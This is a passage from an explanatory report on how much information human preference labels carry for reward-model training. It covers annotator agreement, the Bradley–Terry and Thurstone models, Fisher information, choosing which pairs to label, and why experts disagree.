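The conversion assumes that experts are equally likely to err on every pair. Suppose instead that 42% of pairs have an obvious winner, which every expert picks. On the other 58%, neither output is better, and each expert picks at random. Two experts then agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the others, which is again 71% of all pairs.

Real labels probably lie between these two cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a similar range, from labels that express a stable preference to labels from people who had no preference.

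In the coin-flip case, labels on clear pairs carry a full bit each and the others carry nothing, for an average of 0.42 bits, somewhat more than the 0.33 bits in the table. The share of clear pairs is 2a − 1, so kappa can also be read as the fraction of pairs on which the experts can see a difference.

These two cases are the extremes. If experts pick independently and agree 71% of the time, a label carries an average of 0.33 to 0.42 bits about how experts lean on its pair, whatever the mixture of easy and hard pairs. The range is 0.15 to 0.20 bits at 60% agreement and 0.49 to 0.60 at 80%. The average is lowest when all pairs are equally hard, because a label's information rises faster and faster as agreement on its pair increases. A buyer can therefore estimate the information per label fairly well without knowing which pairs are hard.

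The difference matters much more when the buyer decides whether to pay for repeated labels. If every expert has an 18% chance of mislabeling any pair, a majority vote of three cuts errors by more than half. If experts disagree only because they guess on pairs that have no right answer, extra votes don't reduce errors, since the experts already label the clear pairs correctly.

Collecting three labels per pair doesn't show which case applies. All three pairings of annotators agree when the labels are unanimous, and one of the three agrees when the labels split two to one. If a is the rate at which two annotators agree and u is the share of unanimous pairs, then a = u + (1 − u)/3, so u = (3a − 1)/2. At 71% agreement, 56.5% of pairs must be unanimous, whatever the cause of the disagreement. For Lv and colleagues, the formula gives 57.1%, and they report 57.8%.

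For the same reason, a test in *TripScore* is weaker than it looks. The paper used its accuracy estimate to predict how often all three annotators would agree, and the prediction closely matched the observed 59.0%. If the annotators never gave three different answers, a 71.7% agreement rate between pairs of annotators would mean that all three agreed 57.5% of the time. Three different answers are possible, but they change this share only a little, so almost any explanation of the disagreement would have predicted a similar figure.

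Five labels per pair are enough to distinguish a uniform error rate from a mixture of clear pairs and pairs that experts label at random. Experts would agree unanimously on 38% of pairs in the first case and 46% in the second. With about 170 pairs, that difference would be two standard errors. A buyer could run this test on a small sample before deciding how many labels to buy for the remaining pairs.

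Experts may also disagree because they hold different opinions, and asking the same person twice helps detect this. Hashimoto, Bernstein and colleagues developed a method that uses each annotator's consistency over time to separate stable opinions from noise. All the conversions above also fail if experts make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes raise agreement without raising accuracy.

### Why a model can agree with experts more than they agree with each other

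Researchers often treat the agreement rate between experts as the highest score a model can reach. Lv and colleagues call their 71.4% agreement rate a practical upper bound for models trained on their labels. Their best model, which writes scoring criteria for reports, picked the preferred report 65.7% of the time. They attribute most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs.

The bound is correct only if experts disagree solely because they choose at random on some pairs. The test labels are majority votes of three experts. If each expert is right 83% of the time on every pair, the majority is right about 92% of the time, and so a perfect model would match the labels at that rate. If the experts instead see a clear winner on 43% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, a perfect model would match the labels on all of the clear pairs and half of the others, for a score of 71.4%. The model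 may therefore be close to the highest achievable score or more than 25 points below it.

Even when a model is tested against one expert's labels, it can score higher than the rate at which experts agree with each other. Two experts who are each 82% accurate agree on 71% of pairs because both make mistakes. A model that made no mistakes would agree with either of them 82% of the time. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) confirmed in simulations that models can beat the agreement between annotators, especially when the annotators are noisy and apply different standards.

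Real experts can also agree with a model more than with each other. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, a company's report on its own search product, Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) had three biomedical experts check whether AI answers stated certain required facts. The average kappa was 0.48 between two experts and 0.59 between Claude Sonnet 5 and an expert. With two balanced labels and independent errors, a perfect judge would reach the square root of 0.48, or about 0.69. That figure is only a rough guide because these experts chose from three labels, but it suggests that an imperfect judge could easily reach 0.59. Dorm and Vesterbacka likewise interpret their result as alignment with a noisy panel rather than superiority to it.

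Averaging the experts' judgments makes a model look even better. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares AI judges with clinically trained experts who rated emotional support from chatbots. On one quality, the kappa between the two experts was only 0.40, but two AI judges had kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 with the experts' average. The paper warns against concluding that the AI judges were better, because an average has less individual noise than either expert's rating.

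A buyer can correct a model's score for the experts' errors. If an expert is right with probability q, the model is right with probability r, and their errors are independent, they agree at the rate rq + (1 − r)(1 − q). GDPval's automated grader agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time. Ignoring ties, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 74%, compared with 82% for the experts. This 8-point difference in accuracy is larger than the 5-point difference between the grader's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other.

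### Agreement depends on the systems compared

The same experts agree less when the outputs are closer in quality. Hwang and colleagues found 73.1% agreement for the two systems furthest apart in quality and 55.3% for the two best. With three systems, agreement was 64.1% when the systems ranged in quality and 57.0% for the three best.

Graders in GDPval also agreed most on the least capable models. Part of that agreement requires no judgment about the particular piece of work. GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, beat the human professional in only 12.5% of comparisons. Leaving ties aside, two graders who chose at random, each picking the human's work 87.5% of the time, would agree 78% of the time. High agreement on such a model shows that graders know it usually loses, which the buyer could have learned from the win rate alone.

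Kappa in the data of Lv and colleagues also varied by subject, from 0.503 for law and regulation to 0.348 for the arts. If errors were equally likely on every pair within a subject, a label in law would carry about 0.40 bits of information on which report is better, and a label in the arts about 0.27. Measuring a small gap would take 2.0 times as many labels in law as it would with error-free labels, and 2.9 times as many in the arts.

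These researchers deliberately made their experts' task harder by filtering out weak reports and keeping the two best for each question, because obvious pairs teach a model less about fine differences. A supplier who wanted to advertise high agreement could make the task easier instead. If it added an equal number of pairs in which one answer is gibberish to a dataset with 71% agreement, agreement would rise to about 85%, and the accuracy calculated from the formula would rise from 82% to 92%. The experts would be no better than before, and a reward model that already rejects gibberish would learn almost nothing from the new labels.

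## What the Bradley–Terry model says one label reveals

Experts agree less often when two outputs are close in quality, so a single error rate can't describe every pair. The Bradley–Terry model replaces it with a rate that depends on the pair. Each output has a score, and the difference between two scores is the quality gap. If A scores g points higher than B, an annotator picks A with probability

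σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)).

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. It is near 0% when A is far worse, 50% when the scores are equal, and near 100% when A is far better. Each extra point in the gap multiplies the odds of picking A by about 2.7, so the odds are 2.7 to 1 at a gap of 1, 7.4 to 1 at a gap of 2, and 55 to 1 at a gap of 4. The InstructGPT reward model uses the same rule, so its score differences represent log odds.

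### A scale built from inconsistency

People who compare the same two things repeatedly don't always give the same answer. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone concluded from this that the excellence a person perceives in, say, a handwriting specimen fluctuates from one occasion to the next. The person picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment. The picks reverse more often when the specimens are closer in excellence, so the share of reversals shows how far apart they are. Thurstone used the size of the fluctuation as his unit of distance.

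His law describes one observer who judges each pair many times. He thought it could also describe a group in which each person judges once, provided the group was not split by "prejudices for or against particular elements" of the specimen. Buyers of preference labels rely on the group version because they rarely ask the same physician to judge a pair twice.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. Each item has a positive "worth", and the chance of choosing an item is its share of the pair's combined worth, so an item worth 3 beats an item worth 1 three times in four. The score in the formula above is the logarithm of the worth. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits Ernst Zermelo with proposing the same model for chess in 1929.

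Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label can carry information about pairs that no annotator has compared. In one of Bradley's taste-test examples, tasters made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. Nobody compared the third version with the fourth, but tasters compared both with the other two. The third version's fitted score was 0.47 higher than the fourth's, so the model predicts that 62% of tasters would prefer the third.

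*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows how a group of annotators could produce the logistic curve. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each answer's true score and picks the answer with the higher total. If the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution, the picks follow the Bradley–Terry model. A normal distribution gives Thurstone's model instead. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects other arguments for the formula, including that it is the simplest model that meets certain plausible constraints. These arguments don't prove that experts behave this way, though Bradley reports that the model usually fitted his food and consumer data well.

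The picks depend only on the ratio of the gap to the noise, so the fitted scores have no unit of their own. If a panel became half as noisy, a gap of 1 would become a gap of 2, and the share of picks for the better answer would rise from 73% to 88%, even though neither answer had changed. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example in which judges prefer specimen B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time. The distance from B to C is still one and a half times the distance from A to B, because perceptions of C vary more.

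### Order and size

A buyer may want to know which output is better (the order) or by how much (the size of the gap). The same label can be good evidence for one and poor evidence for the other. Fisher information measures how precisely the gap can be estimated from a label, and it can be derived from the model in three steps.

1. When the assumed gap rises slightly, the log of the probability of the observed label changes at the rate 1 − σ(g) if the annotator picked A, and −σ(g) if the annotator picked B.
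2. Fisher information is the average square of that rate: σ(1 − σ)² + (1 − σ)σ² = σ(1 − σ).
3. After n independent labels on the pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n · σ(1 − σ)).

| Quality gap | Chance of picking the better output | Bits about which is better | Fisher information about the gap | Labels to measure the gap with a standard error of 0.25 | Labels for a majority that is right 97.5% of the time |
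|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 64 | No better output |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.007 | 0.25 | 65 | About 380 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 81 | 17 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 | 0.10 | 152 | 5 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.87 | 0.02 | 906 | 1 |

The third column is for a buyer who knows the size of the gap but considers both directions equally likely. As the gap grows down the table, a label carries more bits about the order and less Fisher information about the size of the gap. At a gap of 0.2, a label gives almost no evidence of which answer is better, but it is nearly as useful as a label can be for measuring the gap. At a gap of 4, one label nearly settles the order, while measuring the gap takes about 900 labels.

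Those 900 labels would include only about 16 picks of the worse answer, and the precision depends almost entirely on that count. The squared standard error is roughly one over the number of picks for A plus one over the number for B, so the smaller count contributes most of it. Thurstone had already warned that observed shares of 0.99 and 0.55 are not equally reliable. His formula gives the 0.55 share about nine times the weight of the 0.99 share, and the Bradley–Terry model gives it 25 times the weight.

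Fisher information is also half the rate at which two independent annotators disagree about the pair. Pairs with one gibberish response would therefore raise a supplier's agreement rate but contribute almost nothing to measuring gaps.

The number of labels needed to tell which item ranks higher varies inversely with the square of the gap when the gap is small. Near zero, the logistic curve is almost a straight line with a slope of one quarter, so a gap of g raises the preferred item's expected share of picks to about 50% plus g/4. That share is two standard errors from an even split after about 16/g² labels, which gives the same 400 labels as before for a 55–45 split (a gap of 0.2) and 1,600 for a gap of 0.1.

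Xing proves that no way of analysing independent labels avoids this inverse-square growth. Collecting labels only until one answer has a large enough lead can cut the average number of labels by about half, but halving the gap still quadruples that number.

### What reversals reveal

Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators pick the lower-scored output 48% of the time when the score gap is 0.1 and almost never when it is 10, so the frequency of these picks determines the size of the gap. If annotators always picked the higher-scored output, both gaps would produce identical labels.

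A single label can't show how often A beats B. If a buyer thinks A and B are equally likely to be better, the first label is equally likely to favor either one, whatever the size of the gap between them. That label alone therefore carries no information about the size of the gap. A second label on the same pair does carry some, because two labels match 61% of the time when the gap is 1 and 96% of the time when it is 4.

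When no reversals appear, the model gives no finite estimate of the gap. Bradley considers a version of his taste test in which two products always beat the other two. The fitted worth of the losing products falls to zero, which makes the gap between winners and losers infinite. Yet a batch of 50 labels has a 40% chance of containing no reversals even when the true gap is 4. The buyer can still put a lower limit on the gap. If all 50 labels favour B, gaps below about 2.8 are implausible at the usual 95% level. That limit assumes that the annotators' noise would have shown up on a closer pair.

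Most training sets contain no repeated labels. Sun and colleagues contrast a public leaderboard, where 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, with typical reward-model data, in which each answer appears in only one comparison. A reward model therefore has to estimate the size of a score gap from how often labels reverse among similar pairs. If physicians usually pick the answer that mentions a follow-up test, but often pick the other one, the model learns a modest score difference for that feature.

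### Whether picks can show how much better an output is

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, argue that preference labels can produce models that are far from optimal, even with unlimited, error-free labels. They consider a language model that has several strategies for answering and can't always tell which one suits the question. The values below fit one of their examples, in which the model has to use the same strategy for three questions.

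| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

C is the best choice overall, although it is not the best on any single question. Error-free annotators prefer A to C on the first two questions and B to C on the third. They would give the same labels if C were worth only 0.1 on every question, which would make A the right choice. No algorithm can distinguish the two cases from the labels. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and any pretrained model, there is some objective on which the best achievable value exceeds the value achieved by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

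They suggest that this happens when language models check and revise their own reasoning. Such backtracking helps on hard problems but makes answers to easy ones longer. For each of 50 questions, they generated two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between them in place of a human annotator. Gemini preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases.

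In principle, noise removes the ambiguity in the example. If the values are Bradley–Terry scores, annotators pick A over C on the first question 52% of the time when C is worth 0.9 and 71% of the time when it is worth 0.1. With enough labels, a buyer can tell the two cases apart. Zhao and colleagues accept that earlier work proved results of this kind, but they doubt that buyers can rely on them.

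They doubt whether reversals track the strength of a preference at all. An annotator may pick the shorter of two correct answers every time because length is easy to see, even though the difference matters little. A serious difference that annotators fail to notice can produce an even split.

A buyer also has to know how noise relates to the gap in strength between two answers. The logistic and normal curves are hard to tell apart for closely matched pairs, and Bradley found that they give very similar results in practice. They diverge for lopsided pairs. If both curves assign a gap of 1 to a 73% share, a 98% share means a gap of 4 under the logistic curve and 3.4 under the normal curve. Random flips cause a larger error. With 18% of labels flipped, the better answer in a pair with a gap of 4 gets 81% of the picks, which a buyer who ignores the flips would read as a gap of 1.4.

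Their last objection holds even when the buyer knows the noise model exactly. Suppose the buyer wants to maximize the worth in Bradley and Terry's original formula instead of its logarithm. If two answers to one question are worth 0.9 and 0.3, they split the picks 75–25, and so do two answers to another question if they are worth 0.09 and 0.03. The labels reveal the ratio within each question, but not that the first question has ten times as much at stake. Zhao and colleagues prove that the potential loss then grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies.

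The Bradley–Terry mathematics still holds despite these arguments, but much of the information it gives about size comes from the assumed noise. A buyer who only wants the best answer to each question can mostly do without that information. Sun and colleagues point out that a reward model used this way needs to put answers in the right order, so stretching the scale does no harm if it preserves the order. Size matters when one choice has to serve many questions, as in the table. For that case, Zhao and colleagues recommend adding a few direct numerical scores.

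### Which pairs to label

Before buying a label, a buyer usually has some idea of the gap. The information the label is expected to give about the gap is the entropy of the predicted label minus the average entropy that would remain if the buyer knew the gap:

I = H(average of σ(g)) − average of H(σ(g)).

The figures below assume that the buyer's uncertainty about the gap follows a bell curve centred on zero.

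| Standard deviation of the gap | Expected bits about the gap |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.58 |

In every row the buyer predicts a 50–50 split, so the label has one bit of entropy, but the information it carries varies by a factor of 14 across the rows. In the top row the buyer is fairly sure that the answers are close, so most of the label's entropy is noise. In the bottom row one answer is probably much better and the buyer doesn't know which, so the label is more informative.

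This calculation is consistent with experts' agreement rates. If the gaps had a standard deviation of about 2.15, two annotators would agree on 71% of pairs, and a label would carry 0.36 bits about the gap. That is within the range of 0.33 to 0.42 bits that follows from 71% agreement alone.

When the buyer already knows the gap to within a small margin, the expected information in bits is about 0.72 times the Fisher information times the variance of the buyer's estimate. Xing proves a version of this formula. A label therefore carries more information when the gap is moderate and uncertain. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5, a label carries about 0.003 bits for a pair with an expected gap of 4, compared with 0.04 bits for a pair with an expected gap of zero.

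In a reward model that adds up weighted features, a label gives information only about the weights of features on which the two answers differ. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) therefore recommend pairs that cover a wide range of feature differences and also have moderate score differences. They compare a pair with a very large score difference to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

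One study tested eight ways of choosing pairs, using answers from three language models and an existing reward model as the annotator. The methods that maximized a summary of the total Fisher information gave the best and most stable results. They beat choosing the pairs closest to 50–50, a method that ignores the variety of features, and choosing the pairs with the largest predicted differences. Retraining after small batches also helped, because the choice of pairs depends on the current estimates.

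Choosing pairs carefully can greatly reduce the number of comparisons a buyer needs to rank a fixed set of items. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) describes a simulation with 100 items, paired by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that one item beats the other. This method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairing needed more than 17,500 to overtake it. The potential reduction is smaller for a reward model's training set, in which thousands of answers each appear once.

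Even for ranking, the best way to choose pairs can depend on the noise level. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that choosing the most uncertain pairs recovered rankings most accurately at low to moderate noise. At the highest noise levels, they got better rankings by choosing the comparison expected to most separate the items' estimated scores relative to the remaining uncertainty. They also cite a warning from educational testing that adaptive pairing can inflate the usual measures of reliability, so a buyer who chooses pairs adaptively should check the ranking against a separate random sample.

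### A simulation with 300,000 noisy labels

In the noisy run of their September 2026 scaling study, Aouad and colleagues drew 300,000 labels exactly according to the Bradley–Terry rule. The probability that a label preferred the first answer to the second was σ(g), where g was the large reward model's score for the first answer minus its score for the second. This reversed 33.6% of the labels. The pairs came from 1,000 prompts with 600 answers each, and each answer appeared in only one pair.

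A bell curve of gaps with a standard deviation of 0.92 would produce that share of reversals. Two annotators with this reversal rate would agree on only 58% of pairs, and a label would carry about 0.12 bits about its pair's gap, a third of the figure for experts who agree 71% of the time. The reversals would fall mainly on close pairs, with an average gap of 0.56 where the label was reversed and 0.82 where it was not. They would therefore be less harmful than random flips at the same rate, which would affect obvious pairs as often as close ones.

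For the smallest reward model trained on these noisy labels, the √(log M) curve, where M is the number of labels, explained 95% of the variation in improvement, compared with 99% without noise. A curve proportional to log M fitted the noisy results slightly better, so those results don't establish the exact shape of the relationship between improvement and the number of labels.

Their theory gives the same upper limit on improvement with and without noise. To show that noisy labels can approach that limit, they analyse a design in which annotators compare every answer in a limited set with every other, and the buyer ranks the answers by their share of wins. With 300,000 labels, the set would contain 774 answers, each compared 773 times, and the reversals would largely average out. In the experiment, no answer appeared twice, so the reward models had to average over similar answers instead,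 and evidently did.

The simulated annotator's reversals depended only on the score difference, and the reward models were trained with the matching formula. Human experts may also reverse their picks because they are tired, missed something or hold different views. The experiment included none of these causes.

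## When disagreement is not error and agreement is not accuracy

The calculations so far assume that each pair of outputs has one true quality gap, which annotators judge imperfectly. Under that assumption, disagreement is noise and agreement is evidence of accuracy, but both inferences can be wrong.

Suppose two answers describe a treatment. 60% of physicians always pick B because it includes every follow-up step, and the other 40% always pick A because it gives only the drug and the duration. One physician's label gives a full bit about that physician's preference to a buyer who had no idea of it. If the buyer also doesn't know which answer most physicians prefer, the label gives only 0.03 bits about the majority's preference and about 0.001 bits about what the next physician will pick. The agreement formula would assign these physicians a 40% error rate, even though none of them made a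 mistake. A buyer who believed that rate might pay for more careful annotators, who would disagree just as often.

### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of chatbot replies. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. HelpSteer2 annotators scored each reply separately, so the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in scores. Leaving out pairs on which annotators expressed only ties or slight preferences, they found opposite picks on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% and 15% of pairs, respectively, annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, which is hard to explain as a close call.

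They then read samples of these pairs and listed the likely causes, often several for one pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and few from annotator errors. Their category for mistakes covers false or garbled content in the replies, which one annotator may notice and another miss, so even some of that disagreement comes from uneven knowledge rather than carelessness. But the researchers inferred the causes from the texts. When annotators disagree about two replies that differ in length, they may have firm views about length, or they may each be making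 a choice they would reverse the next day.

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predicted about as strong a preference when annotators disagreed about a pair as when they agreed. This happened even when the models were trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority label.

### Experts and crowd workers

In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two people screened for expertise labeled each pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used these labels to check whether it matters which group a buyer hires. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs, but annotators could call a tie, so not all of these were opposite picks. When two people disagree, picking a majority label requires an arbitrary rule, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The two groups gave different labels on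 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. In a smaller comparison on MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items.

Random error alone could produce reversals at about this rate. If four people each err independently 18% of the time, and we keep only the comparisons where the first two agree and the last two agree, the first two will contradict the last two 8.8% of the time. The 9.2% therefore doesn't establish that experts and crowd workers have different standards. A better test would check whether an expert disagrees with a crowd worker more often than with another expert.

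Whatever caused the reversals, experts and crowd workers ranked the six language models that wrote the replies in the same order. A model's win rate is an average, so reversals in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model takes part in 1,000 comparisons and the second panel reverses 92 of them. If 46 wins become losses and 46 losses become wins, the win rate does not change. If the split is 60 to 32, it changes by 2.8 points.

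The stable ranking reflects the spacing of the six models more than the reliability of the labels. Switching panels moved the win rates by about 1.9 points (one standard deviation), and most of the models were further apart than that. The closest two were 0.8 points apart, and Jha put the chance that they would swap at 38%. Resampling the data changed the position of at least one model 28% of the time. With ten models spread over the same range, the estimated chance of such a change rises to 86%, and with twenty a change is nearly certain.

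Labeling errors don't cancel out for a buyer who uses labels one at a time. If a test set records the wrong winner for a question about drug interactions, a correct label on a question about fractures doesn't fix it. A reward model largely averages out random differences between panels, but it learns consistent ones. If experts preferred shorter answers than crowd workers do, more crowd labels would only make the model match the crowd's preference more closely.

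Jha also tested three AI judges. All three agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The judges' preferences may resemble the crowd's, or the expert labels may be noisier.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

Suppose two physicians compare 100 pairs. On 80 of them the difference is visible, and each physician is right 90% of the time. On the other 20, the more polished answer contains a subtle flaw, and each physician picks it 90% of the time. They agree on 82% of all pairs, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 90% and 0.53 bits per label. Their actual accuracy is 74%, and a label carries 0.17 bits about which answer is better. Hiring more physicians like them would raise the accuracy of the majority vote to 80% at most, because a large panel would almost certainly pick the flawed answer on all 20 hard pairs.

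*Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes on AI answers that cite web pages. Citations that supported the claim raised an answer's chance of winning (coefficient 0.29), but irrelevant citations raised it almost as much (0.27). Voters who reward irrelevant citations will agree with each other, but their agreement is not evidence that the cited pages support the answer's claims.

Other groups of annotators did better. *SciArena* (2025) found that users of a platform for questions about scientific literature clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges penalized answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. A reader can see that kind of mismatch on the page, but has to open a source to check whether it supports a claim. People are probably more likely to miss the same errors when checking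 takes effort.

Annotators who agree may also have overlooked the same parts of an answer. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 crowd workers had to move a mouse over blurred text to read it, which recorded what each person looked at in 1,000 pairs. The words they skipped clustered near the ends of the responses, and they skipped an average of 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. Annotators who agreed had read about the same share of the text as those who disagreed, and the researchers took this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm quality. But two people who both skip the last paragraph can easily agree, even if that paragraph contains a warning about a dangerous interaction.

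AI judges share mistakes too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company, and that more accurate judges didn't necessarily err more independently. The paper proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges whose errors tend to coincide. Measuring that tendency requires some pairs with known answers.

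### Close pairs and hidden differences

The Bradley–Terry model treats an even split as a sign that two outputs are close in quality. Xing separates two reasons for such a split: the outputs may really be close, or they may differ a great deal in a way that annotators rarely notice. In Xing's model, the log odds of picking A over B are

default lean + β × quality gap.

Here the quality gap is the difference a careful annotator would perceive after considering everything relevant, and β measures how strongly that difference affects the label. With no default lean, β = 1 gives the ordinary logistic model, and β = 0 makes the label the uninformative coin flip described earlier, even if one answer would harm the patient.

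If the gap is 2 but β is only 0.2, annotators pick the better answer about 60% of the time, the same rate as with full attention (β = 1) and a gap of 0.4. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives a gap of 0.4 in both cases.

When attention (β) is low, more labels are needed. Xing shows that one label's Fisher information about the gap is β² × q(1 − q), where q is the chance of picking A. The β is squared because each extra point of quality moves the log odds by β, and Fisher information averages the square of that effect. For nearly even pairs, a β of 0.2 leaves 4% of the information available at β = 1, so measuring the gap takes 25 times as many labels. Identifying the better answer when the gap is 2 would take roughly 100 labels instead of 5.

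That calculation assumes the buyer knows β. If β is unknown, the buyer can estimate only the product of β and the gap, no matter how many labels they collect.

People vary widely in how strongly the gap between two options affects their choices. Xing reanalysed a perceptual experiment in which 25 participants judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the size of every gap was known. The effect of the gap on the log odds of a correct choice was six times as large for the most sensitive participant as for the least sensitive. On nearly even pairs, one label from the most sensitive participant therefore carried 36 times as much Fisher information about the gap as one from the least sensitive. Judging angles is much simpler than judging medical advice, and the six-fold range reflects differences in eyesight and effort as well as attention.

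Annotators' default lean includes habits such as a taste for tidy formatting. If B is better by 1 point but A's tidiness is worth 2 points, annotators who pay full attention to quality still pick A 73% of the time. When tidiness adds a fixed amount to each answer's appeal, a single Bradley–Terry score fits the labels perfectly, so a good fit doesn't prove that the score measures quality.

### When one score doesn't fit

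If attention varies from pair to pair, fitting a single score can put answers in the wrong order even when most annotators are right about every pair. Xing gives an example with three answers whose true scores are A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0. The table shows a version in which each pair is compared equally often.

| Pair | True gap | β | Picks for the better answer | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
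| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The fitted scores are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C, so A, the best answer, comes second. C's weakness is obvious next to B but hard to notice next to A, perhaps because B covers the same points and makes the omission plain. When every pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry ranking follows each answer's overall share of wins. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 88% of those with C, an average of 64%, while A wins 60% against each. With more labels, the model would still wrongly rank B above A, but with less statistical uncertainty.

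If a single score explained the preferences, the log odds for A over B and B over C would add up to the log odds for A over C. Here they add up to 2.4, which would mean that 92% of annotators pick A over C. Only 60% do, which suggests that a single score does not fit these data. Mathematicians call the part of the data that no score can explain the cyclic component, because it makes the log odds around a loop add up to something other than zero.

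Real disagreement also produces cycles. Suppose one physician ranks the answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three physicians prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best fit with one score per answer gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, which loses 0.08 bits of information per label about how the physicians vote.

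Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two language models. The analysis excluded ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes, which left 32 models and 15,001 votes. The cyclic component made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds. In votes simulated from a single-score model, it averaged 2.5%, and the chance of reaching 4.2% through sampling noise was 0.8%.

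Using one score per model lost little information about how people vote, only 0.0034 bits per vote, or about 0.0013 bits after correcting for sampling noise. A single score is therefore a good summary for ranking chatbots by popularity.

Limited attention may not have caused the cycles. Votes from many people on many prompts can form cycles for the same reason that the three physicians' rankings do, and the website chose which models to compare. Xing calls the result consistent with the attention model but doesn't treat it as proof. The evidence is also weaker when ties count as half a win for each side, because the chance of getting such a result from noise rises to 6%. The small loss measures only how well the scores predict votes, so it can't reveal a flaw that every voter misses.

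### Asking the same person twice

A buyer who sees one label per person can't tell stable disagreement between people from inconsistency in each person's answers. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that a 50–50 split fits a panel in which everyone picks at random, a panel in which half always pick A and half always pick B, and a panel that sees no difference but has to choose. These cases call for different responses, but no analysis of anonymous picks can distinguish them.

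Repeated labels from the same people can separate lasting differences between physicians from wavering within each one. If different physicians disagree on 29% of pairs, and a physician who judges a pair again reverses the first label 20% of the time, lasting differences account for the remaining 9 points, or about a third of the variation in labels. The rest comes from wavering. Disagreement would be 50% in both the panel of coin-tossers and the panel with fixed views, but the reversal rate would be 50% in the first and zero in the second. The method assumes that the second judgment is independent of the first, so a physician who remembers the earlier pick will look too consistent.

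Ordinary users often choose differently when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of replies to their own ChatGPT queries after three days and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Ignoring ties, a label that repeats 68% of the time carries about 0.10 bits of information about what the same person will pick three days later. The sample is small, with a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points, but nobody else was better placed to know what these users preferred.

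Some judgments may not reflect any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes an annotator who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The paper examined 44 cases in which someone gave identical replies ratings at least 15 points apart. It attributed 57% of them to the absence of any real preference and 32% to preferences people constructed on the spot from whatever seemed important. These are ratings rather than pairwise labels, and the 44 cases were selected for inconsistency, so the percentages don't show how common such responses are.

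Discarding inconsistent annotators can also change the majority label. In another dataset, which contains harm ratings, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's classification of 18.6% of prompts, because less consistent annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful. Whether the remaining ratings train better models is an open question.

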